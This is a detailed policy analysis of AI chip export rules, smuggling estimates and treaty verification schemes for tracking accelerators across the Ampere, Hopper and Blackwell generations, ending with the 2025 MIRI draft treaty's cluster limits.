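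The Ampere chips in the sales data total about 320,000 H100-equivalents, twenty times the goal quantity. Dropping them from inspection would free 60 checks, which would raise the chance of detection for the other generations from 95.0 to 95.4 percent, but inspectors would have no chance of detecting a diversion of A100s. The H20s total fourteen times the goal quantity, so inspectors can't drop them either. Ampere would fall below 3,700 H100-equivalents only if no more than about 1 percent of the chips still worked.

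Inspectors could also drop a generation if something else already protected it well enough. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) models one inspector who divides a limited budget among several sites. If the inspector can put as much effort into each site as that site needs, the violator's expected payoff in the solution is the same at every inspected site. The inspector skips a site if the violator would do no better there, even without inspection, than at the inspected sites.

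A hidden A100 cluster would be less attractive to a violator because it draws about three times as much power as a Blackwell cluster, so satellites are more likely to find it. Suppose, again as an invented example, that satellites would find a hidden A100 site half the time and a site with newer chips never. Inspectors could then accept a 10 percent chance of missing diverted A100s instead of 5 percent, and the violator would still have no reason to prefer them. But this would only reduce the number of Ampere checks from 60 to about 46. Inspectors could drop Ampere checks altogether only if satellites alone would find the hidden site about 95 percent of the time. The public evidence on satellite searches is far too limited to support such a figure.

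### What undeclared chips do to the result

These detection probabilities apply only to declared chips. Undeclared chips have the same effect as an unchecked generation, since a violator can use them without any risk from random checks. If a state needs 16,000 H100-equivalents and has 8,000 undeclared, it has to take only 8,000 from its declared stock, and the probability of detection falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. If it has 16,000 undeclared, it can leave its declared chips in place, and inspectors will find none missing however many they check.

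Even the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China is far above that amount. If a state secretly held even a fraction of those chips, more checks on declared stock would do nothing to prevent the run. The inspectorate would do better to spend the money looking for the missing chips. The 60 checks on Ampere would be the wrong place to save money, since they cost less than 3 percent of the budget.

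## United States chip export rules and their performance line

An inspectorate that sorts chips by speed needs a legal definition of the chips it covers. United States export law has had one since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell fast AI chips to China. The definition sets a performance line instead of naming generations, so exporters need a licence for any chip above the line, however old its design.

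Export officials want to keep chips out of particular countries, while treaty inspectors would have to account for chips everywhere. Both must set a performance threshold above which chips are covered. The US Commerce Department has changed its threshold several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips to fall below it.

### The 2022 thresholds and the A800 and H800

The first version of the performance line appeared in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rule covered a chip only if its connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide, *Summary of ECCN Changes*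 (2022), the connection speed condition also included chips that someone could program to reach that speed. A manufacturer therefore couldn't escape the rule with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

The A100 narrowly met both conditions, with connections of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992. Nvidia had to lower only one of the two to get below the line, so it released the A800, an A100 with connections of 400 gigabytes per second. It then released the H800, an H100 with connections reduced from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Both were as fast as the original chips in the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that developers use for training.

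Slower connections hinder a large training run because the chips wait longer for each other's results, but engineers can work around much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. By the usual estimate, that run took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the strictest limit proposed for a treaty.

### Total processing performance and performance density

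A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on connections. It kept the figure of 4,800 but renamed the score total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more precisely. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest counts. The A100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is 4,992 in both formats.

The bureau also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that this was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same total power. A chip needs a licence if it fits any row of this table:

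| Category on the control list | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The first two rows come from the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, and the others from Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication. The latter quotes the bureau as saying it went below the 2022 line because some chips there were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

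An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia divided the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the main line, but its density would still be 19.4, so the second row would apply. Nvidia would have to divide the H100 into ten chips to bring each below 1,600, and buyers would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

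The table leaves room for one kind of large chip, with a TPP just below 2,400. The largest piece of silicon that factories can normally print is about 860 square millimetres. At that size, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, which puts it in the third row, so a single-piece chip has to stay below 2,400. A chip just below 2,400 also needs an area of more than 750 square millimetres to keep its density under 3.2.

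Nvidia's H20 fits this description almost exactly. It has a TPP of 2,368, an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 2.9, so it was about as fast as a single-piece chip could be without a licence. The rule did not measure memory bandwidth, which is about 4,000 gigabytes per second on the H20, compared with 3,350 on the H100. The H20 is therefore slow for training but quite good at running finished models.

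### One line across three generations

The bureau has kept the main line at 4,800 while Nvidia's flagships have become eight to twelve times as fast as the A100. The table shows how each rule treats a sale to China, whether or not the chip was on the market when the rule began:

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | 2022 rule | 2023 rule | Licence review since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
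| A100 | 4,992 | 1.04 | Covered | Covered | Case by case |
| A800 | 4,992 | 1.04 | Not covered | Covered | Case by case |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.49 | Not covered | Not covered | Licence required by a separate letter |
| H100, H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 | Covered | Covered | Case by case |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.3 | Not covered | Covered | Case by case |
| B200 | about 40,000 | 8.3 | Covered | Covered | Normally refused |
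| B300 | about 60,000 | 12.5 | Covered | Covered | Normally refused |

The H200's value comes from *BIS Reverses Course*, a guide by the infrastructure company Introl, and the others follow from the chips' peak rates. The B300 scores higher than the B200 only because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster.

When the 4,800 line was new, the A100 was barely above it. Every flagship since then has exceeded it by a growing margin, so a line that once separated the fastest chips from the rest now includes almost every AI chip Nvidia makes for data centres. In the October 2025 snapshot, 84 percent of the chips and 98 percent of the computing power are above the line, and the H20 is the only model below it.

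If the bureau had instead kept the line the same percentage below the current flagship, it would have risen to about 15,200 with the H100 and 38,500 with the B200. The first increase would have exempted the A100, and the second every Hopper chip. Coverage would then have fallen to 27 percent of the chips and 56 percent of the computing power, the same as inspecting only Blackwell, because a line that rises with each flagship covers only the newest generation.

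### Country quotas measured in TPP

In January 2025, the Commerce Department added limits on quantity in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The United States and 18 close allies had no quota, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained largely excluded. Most other countries could each import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027, and approved data-centre companies could import more.

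A quota of this kind limits total speed, whatever the chips' generation. It allowed about 158,000 A100s, 50,000 H100s or 20,000 B200s. Chips below the performance line of 4,800 did not count, so the H20 was still outside the quota. A country could have imported only 13,000 B300s, because the B300 is rated on its speed in another number format, although it is no faster than a B200 at 8 bits.

Under a separate allowance for small orders, a buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of the country's quota. Two such buyers could together have trained a model using 10^25 operations in 90 days.

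The quotas never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it would rescind the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and damaged relations with the countries it ranked lower. So there is no evidence of how well officials could have tracked TPP across more than a hundred countries.

### Decisions on the H20 and H200

In April 2025, the US Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter referred to the speed of the chip's memory and connections, because its total processing performance (TPP) was below the line. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

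On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms. Officials decide case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second, and still generally refuse faster chips. The TPP limit is just above the 20,800 that Introl gives for AMD's MI325X, so this time the bureau designed the threshold to fit existing chips.

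The rule kept the older line, so a chip above 4,800 still needs a licence. The new figure determines only how officials review the application. They can approve an H200 and still know who bought it. They could not have known this if the bureau had raised the older line to 21,000.

Two of the other conditions would be useful in a treaty. First, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, though it may test only a representative sample from each batch. The test shows whether the chips are as slow as the exporter claims, which matters whenever a limit depends on performance. Second, the rule applies only to models already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, so a manufacturer cannot design a new chip just below 21,000 and use the same procedure.

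By 11 May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. If all 880,000 had been H200s, they would have provided 55 times the computing power needed for the hidden run of 10^26 operations.

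Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. An inspectorate would have the same difficulty, because it could know where a chip is without knowing who is using it.

### Which chips the Chip Security Act would track

American officials generally do not know where a chip goes after it reaches its licensed buyer. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to provide a way to confirm that chips abroad have not moved to a prohibited country. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add a version of the act to the annual defence bill.

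This version covers data-centre products in category 3A090, computers that contain them, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items. It therefore includes the A100 and A800 as well as the H100, H200, H800 and every Blackwell chip. The H20 is below the thresholds for 3A090, so the department would have to decide whether it was similar enough. This version excludes gaming cards, ordinary processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States.

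The Commerce Department would have a year to start requiring a tracking mechanism on any chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would therefore need one only if they were re-exported or transferred. For example, an A100 that stayed with its owner in Malaysia would not need a mechanism, but it would if the owner sold it to another Malaysian company. The department could also verify the location of chips exported earlier and enter them in a register. However, its power to demand information refers to people who deal with a chip "being exported", so it is doubtful whether an owner who never resells would have to answer.

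The mechanism could be a signal to a trusted server, an on-site inventory or a statement from a reliable American company, so older chips would not be excluded for technical reasons. The department could not demand a remote off-switch or changes to hardware.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in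 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed had agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

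The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales but does not require location checks. The version in Mast's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would require sellers to get a licence to supply China and several other countries with any chip that has a TPP of 4,800 or more, or that exceeds the lower TPP thresholds combined with density thresholds. A chip would also need a licence if its memory or connections were fast enough, and the memory threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second would cover the H20.

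Mast would ban sales to these countries of any chip with a TPP above 21,000. It would also ban any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. Half a B200, for example, would have a TPP of about 20,000, which is under the first limit, but it would be banned because its density would be at least 23. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the first limit would be 4,800 instead of 21,000. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, but it could not design a new chip of the same speed for China.

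Reports differ on how long the ban would last. Eastland gives at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The June version has no end date, but it allows the department to change the technical limits two years after sending Congress a required AI strategy.

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports of smuggling. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill has passed the Senate. Informants could help with chips of any age, including those that left the United States before anyone kept a register.

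### What smugglers have taken to China

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, equal to 10 percent of China's capacity for training models and 6 percent of its capacity for running them. Higher estimates raise these shares to 40 and 30 percent. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together.

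Nobody has published a reliable count by model, but combining the estimates gives a rough breakdown. Epoch AI's figures imply about 140,000 Blackwell chips in 2025 and fewer than 30,000 A100s in 2024. If the total was 450,000, the remaining 280,000 or slightly more were probably mostly H100s and H200s. That would be about 6 percent of the faster Hopper chips Nvidia sold, compared with about 5 percent of its Blackwell chips and less than 3 percent of its A100s.

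The figures are reasonably consistent, because 140,000 Blackwell chips and 310,000 chips as fast as an H100 would total about 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. But the range around that estimate is wide, and the split between models is less certain than the total.

The cases that reach prosecutors are large. The Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who wrote the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. At $37,000 per chip, $100 million buys about 2,700 B200s, which could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about six weeks. Smugglers charge more, so the real number of chips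 would be somewhat lower.

The small share of old chips in these estimates may be a poor guide to what a government would use for a secret training run. Most buyers were probably companies that wanted to compete commercially and had little reason to smuggle old chips. China had bought many A100s legally before October 2022, and until April 2025 anyone there could order H20s.

### Raising the line or keeping it

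ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the H200 decision by arguing that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". A fixed performance line does eventually reach ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700, based on its advertised speed, which is more than an A100's. Both House amendments avoid covering millions of gamers by exempting products not designed or marketed for data centres, but someone could still install gaming cards in a server.

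Kessler's argument is stronger for export controls than for a treaty. One stated aim of the January 2026 rule is to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. If American companies have moved on to Blackwell, the government can allow Hopper sales to China and the United States will still keep its lead. For a treaty that limits training, the concern is what a given number of chips can do, and better algorithms let an H100 do more than it could in 2022.

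Raising the line would also affect countries differently. Huawei's 910B has a TPP of about 5,120 and its 910C about 12,800, so both are above the present line. The United States would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that covered only chips with a TPP above 15,000, because it would include the H100 but exempt about 1.25 million Huawei chips, which together have the computing power of about 710,000 H100s.

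Keeping the performance line low need not add much work. Companies buy AI chips in bulk, so one licence or declaration can cover thousands of them. The bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year after it made H200 sales possible. Inspections take more work per chip than licences or declarations, but in the worked example the A100s needed only 60 of the 2,130 checks.

It therefore makes sense to require declarations above a low, fixed line and to inspect a larger share of faster chips. If the share inspected is proportional to a chip's speed, a manufacturer gains almost nothing by making a chip slightly slower, because a 1 percent cut in speed makes inspection only 1 percent less likely. Manufacturers could still have an incentive to design chips just below the line. If the H20 were exempt, a state could openly assemble about 107,000 of them, 7 percent of those sold, which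 would be enough for the run of 10^26 operations.

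## Registering every new chip from the factory onward

American export law begins to follow a chip when it leaves the country, while several treaty designs would begin at the factory. The best practical reason to put new chips first is that a handful of companies make nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could start at the production line and know each chip's whole history.

Shavit's 2023 proposal requires a directory of chip owners and, on each new chip, a log that inspectors can trust. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip and log a fingerprint of the model parameters then in the chip's memory. With one fingerprint every ten days on average, a chip in use for 30 days has a 95 percent chance (1 − e^−3) of holding at least one. The owner would later have to produce the record of a training run that results in those parameters, and inspectors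 would check whether the rules allowed that run.

Shavit concludes that this system cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on the older chips it leaves out. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5 percent of chips to stay missing even if the United States and China cooperate. If that share of each Nvidia generation in the October 2025 snapshot stayed missing, the missing chips would total about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Working together for six months at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 10^27 operations, the most lenient of the proposed limits. No single state is likely to hold them all, but a tenth of them could perform 10^26 operations in the same time.

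Shavit therefore urges an early start. The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so a factory register opened at the start of that year would have covered roughly 60 percent of the total by the end.

### Duties for "cutting-edge" chips

An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* illustrates how such a register could work, but does not recommend it as policy. States would ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip carries a unique identifier and keeps its required security features. They would report the location, specifications and identifiers of these chips, and of the machines that make them, to an international organisation. Except for limited periods in transit, they would keep the chips in factories, data centres, warehouses and sites that destroy old chips. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation, so inspectors would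 not have to prove what it had computed.

Baker then goes through the ways a state could cheat and finds at least two checks against each. A factory might make more chips than it reports, so inspectors would put meters on its machines, follow its purchases of materials and monitor what leaves the site. Warehouses would have to keep chips for a minimum period, because otherwise an owner could claim that any chip an inspector asked to see had just been shipped.

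The checks on old chips are weaker. Inspectors could watch a site destroy them, but Baker also suggests that the owner could instead store them until they are "unusable or obsolete". A chip that is obsolete for a company can still be useful to a violator.

The word "cutting-edge" causes a similar difficulty because Baker does not say which chips it covers. If it means the best chips on the market, an A100 would have been on the list in 2021 but not a few years later, even though the chip itself had not changed. A fixed performance threshold avoids this problem.

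### Three tasks and a falling limit

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing power to violate an agreement, inspectors must have control over it. They divide the work into three tasks:

| Task | Done when | Main methods | If the training limit falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from control | No monitored site breaks the rules | Inspectors, cameras, power and network meters, repeating declared computations, shutting down sites | Still feasible, at higher cost |
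| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Every new chip that matters enters a monitored site | Tracking from the factory, bans on outside transfers, control of chip factories | Still feasible for now |
| Detecting hidden capacity | Inspectors have found every existing chip that matters | Satellites, electricity records, sales records, informants | Breaks down first |

Seven of the eight proposals compared would keep a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three mention inspections of chip factories.

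Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep working if the limit is lowered, because it follows each chip individually. A chip has one registry entry and one owner, whether a forbidden run needs 30,000 chips or 300. Searching for hidden capacity, by contrast, means finding buildings that become smaller and more ordinary as the limit falls. Governments also have a drastic fallback for known chips, which is to cut the power to a monitored site or stop production at the few factories involved.

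Control of chip factories would eventually weaken. If simpler chips became good enough to violate the treaty, a state might build a secret factory for them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centres that matter at the same limit.

But they go too far in calling tracking independent of the limit in principle. As they acknowledge, stealing enough chips becomes easier when a violation requires fewer. Nvidia shipped about 3 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 12 million a year at that rate. A six-month run of 10^26 operations needs 16,000 of them, which a violator could collect in a year if one in 740 went missing. For a run of 10^24, one in 74,000 would be enough. The register therefore has to become more accurate in proportion as the limit is lowered, though there is no size at which tracking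 suddenly fails.

Koopmanschap and Barten's optimism about monitored sites also depends on which chips those sites contain. They restrict their scope to AI accelerators, which they say excludes "legacy and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security". A lower limit would weaken the system unless each chip can be verified on its own, which is much harder without security features. They leave for later research whether gaming cards and ordinary processors could be used for violations.

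This leaves the A100's position unclear. It is an AI accelerator, so it falls within their scope, but it lacks many of the newer security features. They suggest that equipment outside the chip could make up for the missing features, but leave open whether this would work in every case.

### One chip from the wafer to the rack

An H100 begins as part of a silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all advanced processors. TSMC prints the finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 H100-sized pieces of silicon, called dies. At this point, a wafer number and a position on the wafer identify each die.

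Some dies don't work, so a factory could hide good ones by reporting them as defective. TSMC would get about 63,000 dies from 1,000 wafers. If inspectors knew the failure rate only to within 5 percentage points, some 3,150 working dies could leave the factory as supposed rejects. That is nearly the number of H100s needed for a run of 10^25 operations in 90 days. The register therefore has to begin with the wafer, and inspectors have to count the rejects and see them destroyed.

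Working dies then go to packaging, where TSMC mounts each one next to stacks of fast memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. An H100 uses five stacks, so the 3,150 stolen dies would need almost 16,000 stacks. The memory makers' delivery records can serve as a rough second count, rough because other companies' chips use the same kind of memory.

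Shavit warns that packaging plants are generally less concentrated than advanced chip factories. This matters less for AI chips at present because TSMC also dominates the type of packaging they need. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale. Setting up a secret packaging line would probably be the harder part of such a theft.

Manufacturers often burn into the chip a serial number that inspectors can read electronically and from the outside. The register should link this number to the wafer position, so that every chip in the records must correspond to a die. Other companies then build the chips into servers, usually eight H100s in each. The register adds the server's number and records each handover during shipping.

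For the final entry, someone has to confirm that the chip has reached its building and record its server and rack, because the buyer's address alone is not enough for inspectors to find it later.

Huawei's chips would need a parallel register, with inspectors in Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten propose stopping production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. China would be unlikely to accept this unless the same rule applied to TSMC.

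### What each generation can prove about itself

A serial number identifies a chip only to someone who can read it. Checking a chip remotely requires attestation, in which the chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about its identity and firmware. A server then compares the statement with the manufacturer's reference values. A copied label would not pass this check, but a genuine chip could pass it while running a forbidden program.

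In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed software to estimate where its chips are. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* reported that Nvidia would offer the software first for Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, and was examining options for those two.

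The product that followed, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supported but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Rubin. The December reports were therefore right about Blackwell's advantage, although Hopper did get part of the service:

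| | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can check the serial number in person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fleet Intelligence can monitor the chip | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Fleet Intelligence offers attestation | No | No | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence therefore offers attestation for only about a quarter of the Nvidia chips in the October 2025 snapshot. But Hopper chips also have attestation, as part of the confidential computing feature that Nvidia introduced with the H100 to protect data while a chip is working on it. A treaty might be able to demand more from Hopper chips than Fleet Intelligence does.

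The location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that returns within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer can show that a chip is close to the server, while a slow one reveals little about where the chip is. Without attestation, however, a decoy near the server could answer for a chip that is somewhere else.

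Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that such checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. She considers visits effective but costly, and video inspections cheaper but easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated images. She suggests using the delay measurements as a first filter and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A chip that stops responding would be a reason to send them, though it may only have broken down.

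Few chips report to Nvidia's service so far. In late November 2026, the company said the service covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is little more than 1 percent of the Hopper and Blackwell chips sold by October 2025. Nvidia also announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no timetable.

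Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that month that only cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status had previously had to enrol. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. The customer installs the software, so a smuggler can leave it out. Under a treaty, a registered chip that never reports would at least be a reason for a visit.

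Firmware updates could add functions to chips already in use. Shavit cites as a precedent Nvidia's use of firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. In 2021, an Nvidia driver release accidentally removed the limit from one model, and the company had to restore it.

Under a treaty, owners would have a stronger motive to remove the update. The chip would have to reject older firmware and any firmware without the manufacturer's signature. It would also have to prove when the owner installed the update, because otherwise the owner could wait to install it until the day before an inspection. For chips that cannot prove this, Shavit suggests permanently attaching each one to an ordinary processor that has the missing security features. The A100s sold since 2022 would fill about 130,000 eight-chip servers, so this would be a large job even if the owners cooperated.

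Built-in security alone is not enough on new chips either. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited physical access can defeat it, and he still wants inspectors to look for damage. Other states would also have to trust the manufacturer. Business Standard reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors after American politicians called for location checks. Shavit recommends making the security hardware's designs open so that every government could examine them.

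### Checks that work on chips of any age

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to provide separate evidence. Only one depends on security features inside the chip. Two use equipment attached to the hardware, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

The attached equipment could work with existing chips. Taps on the network cables would copy the data that chips exchange and check whether it matches the owner's declared work. The strongest versions would be harder to fit to an old server because they would need new hardware around the chips.

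The other kind of equipment measures things like electricity use. From these readings, inspectors would estimate how much computation a site could have done and compare it with the total of its declared jobs, to catch an owner who leaves out a forbidden run. They would also repeat small parts of the declared jobs on a separate computer cluster that both sides trust, to catch an owner who describes a forbidden run as something harmless.

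A site with 10,000 A100s at 40 percent utilisation performs about 3.2 × 10^24 operations a month. If the estimate could be wrong by 10 percent, the owner could hide about 3 × 10^23 operations a month. Over six months, that is almost 2 × 10^24, nearly twice the strictest proposed limit. The same error at a site with 10,000 B200s would conceal eight times as much. Meters therefore don't need to be more precise for old chips than for new ones, as long as engineers can estimate the workload equally well on both.

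Inspectors could not rely on this equipment yet. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around both the built-in and the attached layers until research advances substantially. For example, nobody has developed a reliable way to infer a cluster's work from its network traffic. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

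The six layers are also designed for thousands of chips working for several months. That includes the hidden run of 10^26 operations on any generation of chip, but not a run of 10^24 operations, because that needs only about 510 A100s for six months.

At known sites, the security features missing from Ampere and Hopper chips are a reason to fit meters and taps to their servers first, since inspectors have other evidence from Blackwell chips. Nvidia introduced its location software in the opposite order, starting with Blackwell.

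### Whether the old stock expires by itself

If every new chip enters the register, the stock of hidden chips can only shrink, and some policymakers may conclude that waiting is enough. Suppose that 170,000 H100-equivalents are hidden when the treaty begins, all of them new, and that they last five years on average, as Epoch AI's older estimate assumes. The table shows how many six-month runs the surviving chips could carry out at once. The goal quantity starts at 16,000 H100-equivalents and either stays there or falls to a third of its previous value each year as algorithms improve.

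| Years since the start | H100-equivalents still working | Runs with a fixed goal quantity | Goal quantity if it falls threefold a year | Runs with the falling goal quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170,000 | 11 | 16,000 | 11 |
| 2 | 166,000 | 10 | 1,800 | 93 |
| 4 | 127,000 | 8 | 200 | 640 |
| 6 | 43,000 | 3 | 22 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 3,900 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1,600 |

If the goal quantity stays fixed, the hidden chips stop being a problem within eight years. If it falls, they keep getting more dangerous for almost seven years, and after eight they are still far more dangerous than at the start. The threefold trend may not last that long, but a much slower one would also matter. After eight years, the hidden stock is too small for a single run only if the goal quantity has fallen by less than about 1.2-fold a year.

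Shavit replies that the most worrying training runs may be those at the frontier, which keeps moving towards larger runs. If the goal quantity doubled every year, the hidden stock would fall short of it after little more than three years. This argument works well for a system that monitors a growing industry. But a treaty that limits training is meant to stop that growth, so the relevant case is a falling goal quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten propose studying whether restrictions such as research bans could slow the fall. Without some way to slow it, waiting is hard to justify.

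The table also assumes that hidden chips wear out on schedule. Chips in storage probably age more slowly than chips in use, and a state could repair some chips with parts from others. The failure rate in the Llama 3.1 training run implies an average life of nine years. With that average and the same relative spread in lifetimes, about 64 percent of the hidden chips would still work after eight years, enough for almost seven runs even with a fixed goal quantity.

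Waiting also works only if owners report scrapped chips honestly. The Hopper chips sold by October 2025 amount to 4.65 million H100-equivalents, and owners will retire most of them over the coming years. If owners falsely reported scrapping one in 290 of these chips, a violator would gain another 16,000 H100-equivalents. The date for ending controls on a generation should therefore depend on how much of its computing power could still be missing, compared with the goal quantity at that time.

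## The 2025 draft treaty that counts every generation

A draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 sets no end date for controls on any generation of chips. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. In it, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that limits training, finds existing chips and monitors how their owners use them.

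The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 must report it in advance, give officials supervised access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty has a stricter limit of 10^23, because many are already free to download and no inspectorate could recall them.

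Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, including DeepSeek-V3, that already exceeded the draft's main limit by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more capable.

### Sixteen H100-equivalents in each generation

A few hundred old chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations within months, so the draft also limits how many chips may be kept together without monitoring. A set with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster" and must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, have links between their servers that carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or work together over a network.

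Sixteen H100-equivalents are about 51 A100s or 6 Blackwell chips. The draft adds up the chips' total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in American export rules, and sets the line at 253,440:

| Model | TPP of one chip | Largest set allowed without monitoring | Full eight-chip servers in that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 107 | 13 |
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 50 | 6 |
| H100, H200, H800 | 15,832 | 16 | 2 |
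| B200 | about 40,000 | 6 | 0 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | 4 | 0 |

A university could keep six A100 servers without declaring them, but it would have to declare a single server with eight B200s. How the B300 would count is unclear because the draft defines an H100-equivalent both by 16-bit speed and by TPP. The B300's higher TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, so by 16-bit speed an owner could keep six B300s undeclared, the same number as B200s.

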